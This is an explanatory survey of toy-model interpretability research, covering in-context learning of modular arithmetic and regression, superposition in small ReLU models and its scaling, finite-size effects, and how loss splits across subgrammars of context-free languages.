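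This grouping is weaker evidence for Modular Regression than it may seem, because a × x + b × y is the right answer, and any network that answers correctly has to group the questions by answer somewhere near its output. The researchers looked in the perceptrons for direct signs of addition, like those Nanda and colleagues found in ordinary modular addition, but found no clear ones.

A test with false examples gives some support for the idea that the four-block network combines many examples. In long sequences, one wrong answer among the examples did not affect its performance, and it remained highly robust even when about 40% were wrong. A network that solved two equations from two examples would fail whenever either example was false. The paper treats this robustness as a hint that the network uses a weighted average. The two-block network performed badly with false examples.

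The circles are real structure, but no one has shown that they are all the network uses. Most of the evidence about internal parts is observational. The authors believe the heads without circles are inessential but left careful tests of this to later work. The top two directions also cover only about 40% of the variation in the first-block head's output and about 20% in the second-block head's.

### Where Vaintrob goes further

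Vaintrob takes the results as evidence about how a language model could handle an unfamiliar kind of text. The model might infer the text's hidden properties with a general formula, or search for them with a procedure like gradient descent, adjusting a guess in small steps to reduce the error. Or it might apply many separate heuristics, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, which together produce the right continuation without identifying the language. Vaintrob thinks the generalizing networks of He and colleagues are closest to this last possibility, with Ratio Matching as one of the heuristics.

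The paper's own account is different. It names two algorithms and states that a network trained on enough tasks determines the latent task as it reads the sequence, which is closer to a general formula. Vaintrob acknowledges that he is reading between the lines and that the authors might not agree.

The experiments don't settle whether the four-block network uses a collection of heuristics or a single regression algorithm. Two examples are nearly always enough for exact regression, but the network needed around ten to become accurate. This could be because the heuristics improve as examples accumulate, or because the network carries out the regression algorithm imprecisely.

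The ranking by complexity is also Vaintrob's. It is only rough, because the experiments varied capacity and did not measure the complexity of what a network had learned. Ratio Matching probably has the shortest description, since Modular Regression needs everything Ratio Matching does, plus addition. Storing 256 tasks separately would take about 2,500 bits. If this ranking is right, the partial mechanism is the simplest, and full generalization falls between it and the memorized list. A researcher who simplified such a network as far as possible to isolate its most general mechanism could therefore end up with Ratio Matching.

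Vaintrob also expects two separate grokking transitions, one for questions and one for tasks, and different learning coefficients at the corresponding temperatures. Measuring those coefficients would directly test separation by tempering, but the paper contains no such measurements.

### How good a toy model is it?

Setting p to 29 works well. Ratio Matching answers 29% of questions after ten examples when p is 29, compared with 84% when p is 5, which would be hard to tell apart from full generalization. 29 is also small enough to compare activations for all pairs of questions. Even so, the phase diagrams and training curves took about 90 days of computing on a single graphics processor, and exploratory runs took about as long again.

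He et al. also trained six-block networks with p = 37 and p = 47, at a lower learning rate, and found that networks needed more training tasks to generalize as p grew. The transition therefore isn't peculiar to p = 29. But the study of circuits used only p = 29, so it doesn't show whether the same two algorithms appear at other values.

The explanation of full generalization is less complete than that of partial generalization. The two-block network, which generalizes only in part, is easier to analyze. The authors say that deeper networks were much harder to study and that they don't understand the role of every component in them.

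Representativeness is weaker still, partly because the networks needed training data arranged more carefully than the text used to train language models. When tasks and questions were drawn at random, the loss usually got stuck at around 3.0, not far below the 3.37 of pure guessing. Getting past this required putting every training task in every batch equally often and giving all tasks the same questions. Tasks were also chosen in groups of four that share values of a and b, like the corners of a rectangle.

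Grouping the tasks into rectangles also affects the balance between mechanisms. Four numbers specify a rectangle of four tasks, so a list of 256 tasks could take about 1,200 bits instead of 2,500. The grouping helped the networks learn, but memorizing the tasks may also have taken fewer bits than memorizing random ones.

### What a smooth task cannot show

Linear regression is a simpler task for studying in-context learning. The latent task is the list of weights, and the answers sometimes include noise. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) analyzed this task mathematically for a simplified transformer that has only attention layers and omits the usual step that turns attention scores into shares adding up to 1.

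They proved that a one-layer network reaches the lowest possible loss by taking a single step of gradient descent on the examples. Suppose the hidden weight is 3 and the examples are 1 → 3 and 2 → 6. Starting from 0 with a certain step size, gradient descent gives estimates of 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, halving the error each time. The optimal network also preconditions its step, moving further in some directions than in others to suit the typical spread of the inputs. It takes a smaller step when there are fewer examples. In the simplest case, with 8 weights, the step is 64% of full size for 16 examples and 95% for 160.

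The result is weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues showed that the network carries out one step per layer at some weight settings where the gradient of the loss is zero. They did not prove that training reaches these settings, though their experiments with three layers agreed with the theory.

A network that can take only one step of gradient descent gets all the answers roughly right, but in modular arithmetic a roughly right answer is no better than a random guess. If the network's estimate of a is off by 1, its answer is wrong for every x except 0. A network with limited capacity therefore does better by finding a class of questions it can answer exactly. As a result, Ratio Matching produces a clear pattern of right and wrong answers, whereas one step of gradient descent looks like a less accurate version of three steps.

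The networks in this analysis also saw a new random task in every sequence, so they had no list to memorize. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) restricted training to a fixed set of tasks, with 8 hidden weights and up to 16 noisy examples per sequence. They compared each transformer with two ideal methods. The memorizing method averages the training tasks, strongly favoring those that fit the examples. The generalizing method is ridge regression, which ignores the training tasks and fits new weights to the examples while keeping those weights small.

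With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers closely matched the memorizing method and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards ridge regression. Training on more data from the same tasks brought the network closer to the memorizing method below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it. So although ordinary linear regression doesn't show grokking, the in-context version has its own threshold. But it lacks a distinct strategy that is exactly right on some questions and useless on others.

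Raventós and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay lowers the threshold and that more layers or wider embeddings raise it. The effect of depth agrees with the modular experiments, where six-block networks were the most prone to fall back on memorization.

### Does the trade-off predict which strategy wins?

If networks balance loss against complexity, it should be possible to predict when they memorize. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tested this on two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Networks trained on 128 tasks or fewer ended up memorizing, and those trained on 362 or more ended up with ridge regression. Between 16 and 128 tasks, networks first approached ridge regression and then left it, much like the six-block networks in modular arithmetic. (The thresholds in the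 two regression studies differ by a factor of dozens, so the number itself depends heavily on the network and its training.)

The proposed explanation is that free energy favours simple solutions at first and more accurate ones as examples accumulate. With few tasks, memorizing them is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so networks should memorize from the start. With an intermediate number, memorizing is more accurate but more complex, so networks should learn ridge regression first and switch to memorizing later. With many tasks, memorizing improves accuracy so little that the switch should come very late.

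Carroll and colleagues checked loss and complexity separately. As expected, the gap in loss between the two ideal methods shrank as the number of tasks grew. The local learning coefficient of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary phase began. But above 32 tasks it stopped rising, which they had not expected, and they suspect that these networks only approximated the memorizing method. They could measure complexity only in fully trained networks, so the test doesn't track a single network as it changes strategy.

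*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) made the prediction quantitative by modelling a network's output as a blend of the predictions of a memorizing method and a generalizing method. In one of its tasks, the network is shown balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. In a hypothetical version with two colours, the network trains on only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%. After three red balls in five draws, the memorizing method gives four-to-one odds that the balls came from the 80% urn, so it predicts red with probability 0.68. The generalizing method allows any mixture of colours and predicts red with probability 4/7, or about 0.57. A network that gives the memorizing method a weight of one-quarter would predict about 0.60.

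The weight on memorizing comes from its log-odds, which change with the number of training steps N:

log-odds = γ × N^(1−α) × (loss saved by memorizing) − (extra complexity of memorizing)

The paper estimated complexity by compressing a program for each method, together with any data it stores, and raising the compressed size to a power β. It fitted α, β and γ to the outputs of some networks and tested the formula on others. Without using the weights, the formula matched the outputs closely. It explained 97% of the variance in regression, and the rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn task. Agreement was 0.92 in a third task, in which networks classified items.

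The formula also predicts when a network will switch from generalizing to memorizing. If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio of extra complexity to saved loss quadruples the time to the switch. In the urn experiments, this time did grow faster than the number of tasks, although the last two switches came later than predicted.

This supports the trade-off more strongly than the learning coefficients do, but some of the success comes from fitting. The penalty β fell as the perceptrons got wider, so the formula can describe how larger networks memorize more, but it couldn't have predicted how much more from theory alone. The authors also consider their link between a program's length and its complexity for a transformer too simple.

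The studies disagree about networks trained on very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues reported that these networks keep moving closer to the generalizing method. Wurgaft and colleagues found that they slowly drift towards memorizing, and argue that the full switch may take too long to observe. The theory that Carroll and colleagues use implies that networks should always move away from ridge regression eventually, but above the threshold theirs never did. They consider limited capacity and insufficient training as possible reasons and leave the question open.

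Neither test of the trade-off used modular arithmetic, though Carroll and colleagues mention it as a similar case. It would be a harder test because it involves at least three strategies: a stored list, Ratio Matching and Modular Regression. Wurgaft and colleagues list considering only two strategies as a limitation of their work, though they expect that adding more would be straightforward. Both tests supported the trade-off, but they covered only the choice between memorizing and generalizing, not the choice between partial and full generalization.

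### Symbols without fixed meanings

The circles in modular arithmetic are possible because each symbol always stands for the same number. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removed this condition by using sequences of facts such as "pn = f", where the letters stand for elements of a group and change their meaning from one sequence to the next. A four-layer transformer learned to complete the facts almost perfectly, given enough of them, and could also handle eight-element groups that were absent from its training.

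The model uses several symbolic strategies rather than circles, and each works only on some questions. The simplest is to copy the answer if the same fact has appeared before, or appeared with its letters in the opposite order. Another is to recognize the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged, as 0 does in addition. The most elaborate is elimination. Suppose a group has the elements p, e, f, a and n, the sequence has shown that pf = p, pp = e, pn = f, ee = n and ae = f, and the model must find pe. In a group, changing only the second letter always changes the answer, so the three facts that start with p rule out p, e and f. Changing only the first letter also changes the answer, so ee = n rules out n, which leaves a.

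To tell these strategies apart, Todd and colleagues built sets of sequences that one strategy could solve and simpler strategies could not. The network scored at least 92% on the sets for copying, identity and elimination. They also wrote programs for each strategy and measured how many questions each could answer. On sequences where copying was impossible, recognizing the identity covered 28.7%, elimination another 39.1%, and combining facts by associativity another 16.9%. The total of 84.7% is close to the network's accuracy of 87.3%, averaged over sequences of different lengths.

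They then intervened in the network, which He and colleagues had not done with their attention heads. When they transferred a single head's output from a sequence that allowed copying to one that didn't, the probability of the copied answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. For elimination, they found a 16-dimensional part of the activations that represents which letters belong to the group. Swapping this part between sequences changed the answer as predicted 99.8% of the time.

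The algebra network fits Vaintrob's idea of a collection of heuristics better than the modular arithmetic network he applied it to, but it isn't direct evidence about that earlier network because the two tasks reward different solutions. Networks on both tasks had trouble combining pieces of information. The two-block networks in modular arithmetic could rescale an example but could barely add two together. The algebra network learned to combine facts by associativity last, after copying, identity and elimination, and it answered only about 60% of the questions designed to test that skill.

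## How large must a toy model be to show large-scale behaviour?

Tianyu He and colleagues tried only three moduli (29, 37 and 47), which is a narrow range for judging what changes with size. Researchers have tested a much wider range for superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, causing interference between them. They have trained versions of the same small model with 2 to 10,240 features. Some effects appear in the smallest version, while others need hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and at least one theoretical result may need more neurons than anyone could train.

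### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, designed the model. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high S means sparse features. A matrix W compresses the list to m dimensions, and the same matrix, with its rows and columns swapped, expands it again:

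x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The model's only task is to return its input, and training minimizes the average of

loss = Σ Iᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the best solution is to give each of the m most important features its own dimension and drop the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it can be better for features to share dimensions. Suppose features A and B point in opposite directions along one dimension. If only A is active, at 0.6, the readout for A is 0.6 and the readout for B is −0.6, which the ReLU correctly turns into zero. Errors arise only when A and B are active together.

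The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the error from this sharing for features that are either 0 or 1. If each is active with probability p, sharing gives a total error of 2p², because the model loses both features whenever they coincide. Keeping one feature and always answering 0 for the other gives an error of p. At p = 0.01 the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, so the error from sharing is fifty times smaller. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one-half, or below one-third if the model answers with the dropped feature's average instead of 0. The ReLU is essential because a purely linear readout never captures more than half the variance of either feature.

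Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to represent five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature active in 5% of inputs. The feature directions formed a regular pentagon, so neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the other pairs are 144° apart. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. When only one feature is active, with a value of 1, the five readouts are therefore 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which leaves a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour.

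A negative bias can remove those false readings, but it also lowers the correct one, so the model lengthens its directions to compensate. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a feature at 1 comes back as 1 and its neighbours as 0, but a feature at 0.5 comes back as only 0.28. The trained models used a milder version of this correction.

The table compares some possible arrangements by their average error on inputs with exactly one active feature. Such inputs make up about 20% of the total, while only 2% have more than one active feature.

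| Arrangement of five features | Average error |
|---|---|
| Two on perpendicular axes, three dropped | 0.200 |
| Two opposite pairs, one dropped | 0.067 |
| Pentagon without bias | 0.064 |
| Pentagon with the bias above | 0.032 |

If one feature becomes rarer, dropping it increases the loss less. Elhage and colleagues found that the pentagon first deforms and then suddenly changes into two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. By the figures in the table, this change should happen once that feature is about 40% as common as the others. A real pentagon can persist when the feature is even rarer, because it can change shape.

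### What the smallest models already show

Elhage and colleagues call such a jump a phase change, meaning a discontinuous change in the solution. They don't require the system to be infinite, as physicists do. Unlike a finite Ising magnet, the toy model has a true jump even with a handful of features, because the losses of two solutions cross and the best solution switches from one to the other.

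"Toy Models of Superposition" mapped what happens when a model has one dimension for two features. It varied the importance of one feature from 0.1 to 10 and the share of inputs in which each feature was active from 100% to 1%, training ten models at each point and discarding the worst. The feature whose importance varied was either ignored, stored in superposition or given the dimension to itself.

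The smallest models are also simple enough to solve exactly. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension without biases. He found that some of the transitions are smooth, and he found another outcome for common, important features, in which they point in the same direction and the model cannot distinguish them.

Elhage and colleagues used these sizes, among others:

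| Features | Dimensions or neurons | Main observation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Sharp changes between ignoring, sharing and dedicating |
| 3 | 2 | Similar changes, with more than one way to pair features |
| 5 | 2 | A pentagon, which can collapse into pairs |
| 20 | 5 | Less important features enter superposition first |
| 80 | 20 | Essentially a rescaled version of the 20-feature result |
| 400 | 30 | Features form pairs, triangles, pentagons and a few other shapes |
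| 100 | 40 | Neurons compute absolute values while sharing features |

In the experiments with 400 features, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the model learned. The total number of features did not affect how many the model learned, provided the total was much larger than the number of dimensions. The ratio of learned features to dimensions had therefore stabilized by this size.

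This may be because many of the features form small groups, each occupying its own few dimensions, perpendicular to the rest. A model with 30 dimensions could hold 75 features as fifteen pentagons, with no interference between pentagons. Understanding one pentagon would then be enough to understand nearly the whole model.

Small models can also reveal events that are hard to see in larger ones. During training, their features jump from one arrangement to another, and the loss drops suddenly when they do. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small drops like these.

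The shapes may not carry over to large models. Elhage and colleagues thought them almost "too elegant to be true" and probably at least partly specific to their model. Shi and colleagues report that a related model with a quadratic loss tends to form one large group where the ReLU model forms several small ones. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), the angles of a pentagon appear when each feature is active in 25% of inputs, but at 0.1% there is no clean geometry, only an apparent upper limit on interference. Many features of language are far rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a little-known person who comes up less than once in a million tokens, but whom a language model has still learned about.

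### What needs many dimensions

The pentagon tolerates overlaps as large as −0.81 because the ReLU deletes them. In a space with many dimensions, features can avoid large overlaps altogether. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m, and the chance that the overlap exceeds δ in size is at most 2 × exp(−mδ²/2). It follows that one can pick about exp(mδ²/4) directions at random and have a fair chance that no two overlap by more than δ. This number grows exponentially with m, but the growth starts slowly. For δ = 0.1:

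| Dimensions | Typical overlap | Directions from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 12 |
| 4,000 | 0.016 | 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 72 billion |

Perpendicular axes give m directions with no overlap, so choosing directions at random has no advantage at this tolerance until about 3,200 dimensions. Careful arrangements fit in more directions than random ones, and with a looser tolerance the growth starts at fewer dimensions. Even so, nobody could infer the billions in the last row from experiments with 20 dimensions.

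In larger models, interference also becomes a sum of many small terms that partly cancel. If k other features are active in m dimensions and their overlaps have random signs, the total interference on a readout is around √(k/m), or 0.1 for ten such features in 1,000 dimensions. In the pentagon, a single active feature adds 0.31 or −0.81 to another's readout, and there are too few features for these contributions to average out.

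Shi and colleagues warn that a network may be unable to read back several features at once even if every pair of feature directions is kept apart. For example, three directions at 120° in a plane add up to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same activations as an input with none. The width needed also depends on how the features are read. For a single linear map to recover every combination of k active features, the width has to grow almost as fast as k². A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations needs a width roughly proportional to k.

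The number of features that fit also depends on what stays fixed as the model grows. If each input has at most ten active features, the total number of features can grow exponentially with m. In Elhage and colleagues' model, however, each feature has a fixed probability q of being active, so adding features also adds active features. Their bound on the width is then

m ≥ constant × n × q × ln(1/q)

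so the number of features grows only in proportion to m. If the constant were 1, the limit would be about 22 features per dimension at q = 1% and 145 at q = 0.1%. "Exponential" and "proportional" are both correct descriptions of how capacity grows, but they describe different experiments.

### Computing with shared neurons

The model described so far only stores features and reads them back. Elhage and colleagues also trained a model to output the absolute value of each feature. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could serve 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the trained model shared its 40 neurons among more than 20 features.

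In one arrangement, a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and feeds A's output with weight 1/2 and B's output with weight 2. Each feature reaches its own output at full strength, but A also reaches B's output at four times its strength, and B reaches A's at a quarter. Another neuron suppresses B's output when A would otherwise disturb it. Elhage and colleagues kept the model small so that they could see these details in a diagram.

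Hänni, Mendel, Vaintrob and colleagues (2024) asked how far this sharing can go as networks grow in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. In their main task, a network receives m features, each either 0 or 1, and computes for every pair whether both are 1. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs. A single neuron can handle one pair by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1.

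Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so a neuron responds only when at least two features in its subset are active. To check a particular pair, one averages the neurons connected to both members. Other active features sometimes set off these neurons as well, but if few features are active at once, this adds little to the average. The number of neurons needed grows only as

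(log m)⁸ / ε²

where ε is the largest error allowed.

For very large m, this is far below the number of pairs. But at a million features, as Shi and colleagues point out, the eighth power of log₂ m is already about 25 billion. One neuron per pair would take 500 billion, so the construction appears to need a twentieth as many neurons. Allowing an error of 0.1 multiplies its size by 100, which makes it five times larger than using one neuron per pair. At 1,000 features, the eighth power is 97 million, about 200 times the number of pairs, even before accounting for ε. These comparisons are rough because the theorem leaves constant factors open, but they suggest that a small model's failure to save neurons would be weak evidence against the theorem. Training might also find methods that need fewer neurons than the one in the proof.

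If the input features are in superposition, the width needed grows roughly as √m. For computations with many steps, Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct errors before they accumulate. Handling a million features at each step would then require a width of about 10,000, multiplied by logarithmic factors and the square of the number of active features. Hänni and colleagues say their results are asymptotic and cover only sparse binary features. Their constructions also don't show that training would produce such a network, and researchers dispute the evidence that trained networks compute this way.

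Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already allows a linear readout of "both A and B" for every pair of inputs, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. So a researcher who can read "both A and B" from a wide network's activations can't conclude that the network uses this information. A very narrow network would be less likely to contain it by accident.

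Computing features can also take far more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit for fixed-depth networks whose weights can be set to compute any chosen list of pairs. Leaving out constants, a list of a million pairs requires a width of at least 4,500, while storing the million answers takes about 20 dimensions when few are active. A researcher therefore can't use a storage model to work out how large a network must be to compute the same features.

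### Loss and width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the storage model to study how loss falls as networks widen. They trained models with up to 10,240 features. In many runs, the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, so frequency fell faster when α was larger. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Positive decay removes the weaker directions, while negative decay pushes every direction towards a length of 1.

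With weak superposition, the model represents the most common features well and ignores the others. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, which falls as 1/m^(α−1) in the ideal case. At α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

With strong superposition, the model represents every feature and its loss comes from overlaps. Squared overlaps shrink as 1/m, and so does the loss, so doubling the width m halves it. This held for several kinds of frequency distribution. When α was above about 1.5, the loss fell faster, roughly as 1/m^(2(α−1)), because the remaining loss came mostly from rare features with large overlaps.

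Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, represented by its row in the weight matrix that produces the logits. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. After they subtracted a constant for the unpredictability of text, loss fell as a power of m, with an exponent of −0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied an exponent of −0.88 ± 0.06.

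This is an unusually direct comparison between a toy model and large ones, but it doesn't establish the mechanism. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the overlaps in the language models don't show that training arranged the rows carefully. Liu and colleagues mention that other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m, for example when a network becomes very wide while its dataset stays the same size. The larger language models are also deeper, and they can only conjecture that the loss due to limited depth shrinks at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular account of the final weights, but that they don't identify what causes the loss in the rest of the network.

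### Two more sizes that matter

The models above trained on new random inputs at every step, so they never ran out of data. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) reports a preliminary study of the same model with limited datasets. With little data, the model memorized individual data points by storing them in superposition, and with plenty it stored features. Between these two regimes, the model showed double descent, in which test loss falls, rises and then falls again.

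Storing examples this way makes sense because a model processes only one training example at a time, so examples can't interfere with each other as simultaneous features do. A small model of feature storage therefore still needs a large dataset, because shrinking the dataset along with the model can replace the mechanism a researcher wanted to study.

The number of connections between features also matters. WᵀW gives the effective weight from each feature to every feature, including itself. The pentagon has 25 of these weights. Five connect a feature to itself, as the task requires, and the other 20 are by-products of overlap, which Olah and colleagues call interference weights. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, one of the sizes they used, there are 100 weights that the task requires and 9,900 that it doesn't.

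To distinguish useful weights from interference weights, they removed each weight in turn and measured how much the loss rose. They also trained the model again from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the interference weights became more structured but still didn't fully match between the two models.

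In this model, the useful weights are also mostly larger than the others, so a researcher could find many of them by size alone. In a language model Anthropic had studied earlier, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap by giving the toy model a harder task, in which features affect one another, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. The overlap depended on the settings, and they couldn't keep all the properties they wanted when they trained the model fully.

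Removing weights one by one isn't feasible for a large network, since ten million features would have 100 trillion weights between them. Olah and colleagues therefore tested indicators that need less computation, such as how strongly a weight affects its target on average, against the known answer in the toy model. Some looked promising for finding the weights that matter most to the loss. The researchers ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results from a lab meeting and to have low confidence in its claims.

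### Testing for finite-size effects

A researcher who repeats an experiment at several sizes to check for finite-size effects should hold the relevant ratios fixed. For the storage model, this might mean training with 15, 30 and 60 dimensions while keeping the sparsity and the number of features per dimension the same. The researcher should also compare results as a ratio, such as the number of features learned per dimension, because the raw number will grow with the size of the model.

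The results may converge as the model grows. Suppose the share of features in superposition is 0.62 with 10 dimensions, 0.56 with 20 and 0.53 with 40. Each change is half the one before, so the values seem to be approaching 0.50. The finite-size effect at 10 dimensions would then be about 0.12. If the share instead fell by 0.06 with every doubling, there would be no sign of a limit, and the researcher should report the trend rather than a limiting value.

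In other cases, curves for different system sizes coincide after rescaling. For an Ising magnet on a square grid of side L, the magnetization curve near the critical temperature is different for every L. Multiplying the magnetization by L^(1/8) and the distance from the critical temperature by L makes the curves for all large grids coincide. For strong superposition, the simplest test of this kind is to multiply the loss by m and check whether the result stays constant as m changes.

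Choosing the ratios is the hardest part, because it may be impossible to keep all of them fixed. A toy model with 1,000 features in 40 dimensions has 25 features per dimension, as does a language model with 50,000 tokens and 2,000 dimensions. But Liu and colleagues point out that only about m²/2 directions can all have the same minimal overlap in m dimensions. That limit is 800 in the toy model, fewer than its 1,000 features, and 2 million in the language model, far more than its 50,000 tokens. To stay within the limit, a toy model with 1,000 features needs about 45 dimensions, and one with 10,240 needs about 143. Some of Liu and colleagues' experiments used 1,000 features with 10 to 100 dimensions, so they covered both sides of the 45-dimension threshold.

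The small and large models also have to be trained comparably well. Elhage and colleagues found two-dimensional models much harder to train than three-dimensional ones, and had to run each several times and keep the best. For one five-neuron model, they trained 1,000 copies at each setting. A difference between the best of 1,000 small models and a single large one might come from selection rather than size.

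### When an infinite limit misleads

Making a model larger doesn't always bring it closer to a real network. If a model has only five features, superposition becomes unnecessary once it has five dimensions, so there is none to study in the limit of infinite width. For superposition to remain necessary, the number of features has to grow along with the width.

A less obvious case concerns learning itself. A common way to set up a wide layer is to add up the outputs of N neurons and divide by √N, which keeps the total at a steady size when the weights are random. To change the total by about 1, each neuron only has to change by about 1/√N:

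N neurons × 1/√N (change in each) × 1/√N (scaling) = 1

With 100 neurons, each neuron changes by around 10% during training, and with a million, by around 0.1%. In the infinite-width limit, the network can still fit its training data, but it learns no new features, because its neurons still respond to the same random properties of the input as before training. Someone who studied only this limit would never see a network arrange its embeddings in circles, as small networks do when they learn modular addition.

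Whether an infinitely wide network learns features depends on how it is scaled. If the sum over its N neurons is divided by N and the training steps are made larger to match, each neuron has to change by about 1 however many there are, so the network keeps learning features in the limit. A researcher who relies on an infinite limit therefore has to check that the mechanism appears in finite networks and doesn't fade as they widen.

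The order in which width and dataset size grow can also matter. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier theories predict that loss falls as 1/m if the dataset stays fixed while the width m goes to infinity. If the dataset goes to infinity first, many of the same theories predict an exponent that depends on the data, such as α − 1. At α = 1.2, doubling the width would halve the width-dependent loss in the first case and reduce it by 13% in the second. Real networks have finite widths and datasets, so a researcher has to measure which limit describes them better.

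## Can levels of complexity be kept apart in language-like data?

Text combines spelling rules, syntax, facts and style, and some of these patterns occur thousands of times as often as others. Making a toy model larger does not add this variety to its data. If researchers could separate mechanisms only in arithmetic, they would learn little about language models from the method. Vaintrob opened his January 2025 series with a simple picture of how the parts of a language fit together.

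### Rules, contexts and lists

In this picture, a grammar is a test that accepts some strings and rejects others. Vaintrob's example has two spelling rules: "u" must follow every "q", and "i" comes before "e" except after "c". A string has to satisfy both rules, so they combine by AND.

A network can implement AND by adding logits. Suppose it has one circuit for each rule, and each circuit contributes 0 to a string's score if the string obeys its rule and −5 if it doesn't. The network adds the contributions and takes the exponential of the total, which multiplies the penalties. Here are four ways to spell "quiet":

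| Spelling | "q" circuit | "i before e" circuit | Total | Exponential of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| qiet | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0.0067 |
| queit | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0.0067 |
| qeit | −5 | −5 | −10 | 0.000045 |

If these were the only options, the network would pick the correct spelling 98.7% of the time. Each circuit works without information from the other, so a researcher could study either one alone.

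Contexts combine by OR, since a sentence is plausible if it is good French or good English, and hardly any sentence is both. A network could use an internal switch for this, but Vaintrob points out that adding logits sometimes works here too. Suppose an English circuit subtracts 46 from the logit of any text with Cyrillic letters, and a Russian circuit subtracts 46 from the logit of any text with Latin letters. Pure English and pure Russian each lose 46, and a mixture loses 92. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the network accepts either language and rejects mixtures.

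Memorization is an OR over single examples: accept the string if it is training sentence 1, or training sentence 2, and so on. Vaintrob therefore associates AND with generalization and OR with memorization, and imagines a slider between them. The association is loose, because "French or English" is also an OR, but each of its two branches covers a huge number of sentences, while each branch of a memorized list covers only one. ANDs and ORs also nest, since English is an AND of rules, some of which have lists of exceptions.

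### Loss that splits by subgrammar

To test how a network learns the parts of a language, researchers need data whose parts they already know. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2026) uses context-free grammars, in which each rule replaces a symbol with a string of symbols or words, regardless of what surrounds it. In one of these grammars, N becomes "a N b" with probability 0.6 and "c" with probability 0.4, so the grammar produces "c" 40% of the time, "acb" 24% of the time and "aacbb" 14.4% of the time.

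A subgrammar is a simpler grammar contained in a larger one, and they define two kinds. An inner subgrammar produces everything that one symbol can expand into, as a grammar of noun phrases does within English. Its strings are usually sentence fragments. An outer subgrammar keeps the start symbol but only some of the rules, like a version of English without adjectives, so every sentence it produces is a complete sentence of the full grammar.

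Their main theorem concerns excess loss, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the minimum that the randomness of the language allows. If P(s) is the true probability of a sentence and Q(s) the model's, the excess loss is

D = average over sentences of log(P(s) / Q(s))

By the theorem, D is the sum of the excess losses on the top-level inner subgrammars, plus the excess loss on any fixed words between them. Each subgrammar's excess loss is averaged over all the contexts in which it occurs.

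Suppose a sentence consists of "acb" followed by "xx", a run of x's from a second subgrammar. The true probabilities are 0.24 for "acb" and 0.16 for "xx", and the model gives them 0.12 and 0.04. The model is off by a factor of 2 on the first part and 4 on the second, or 1 bit and 2 bits. For the whole sentence, the true probability is 0.0384 and the model's is 0.0048, so the model is off by a factor of 8, or 3 bits, which is the sum of the errors on the two parts. The same addition works inside each subgrammar, down to those that have no smaller parts.

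Recursion, where a symbol expands into further copies of itself, magnifies errors. For example, a rule might turn S into "x" with probability p and otherwise into an expression with two more S's. If the model predicts each copy equally well wherever it occurs, the excess loss is proportional to 1/(2p − 1), so it quadruples when p falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

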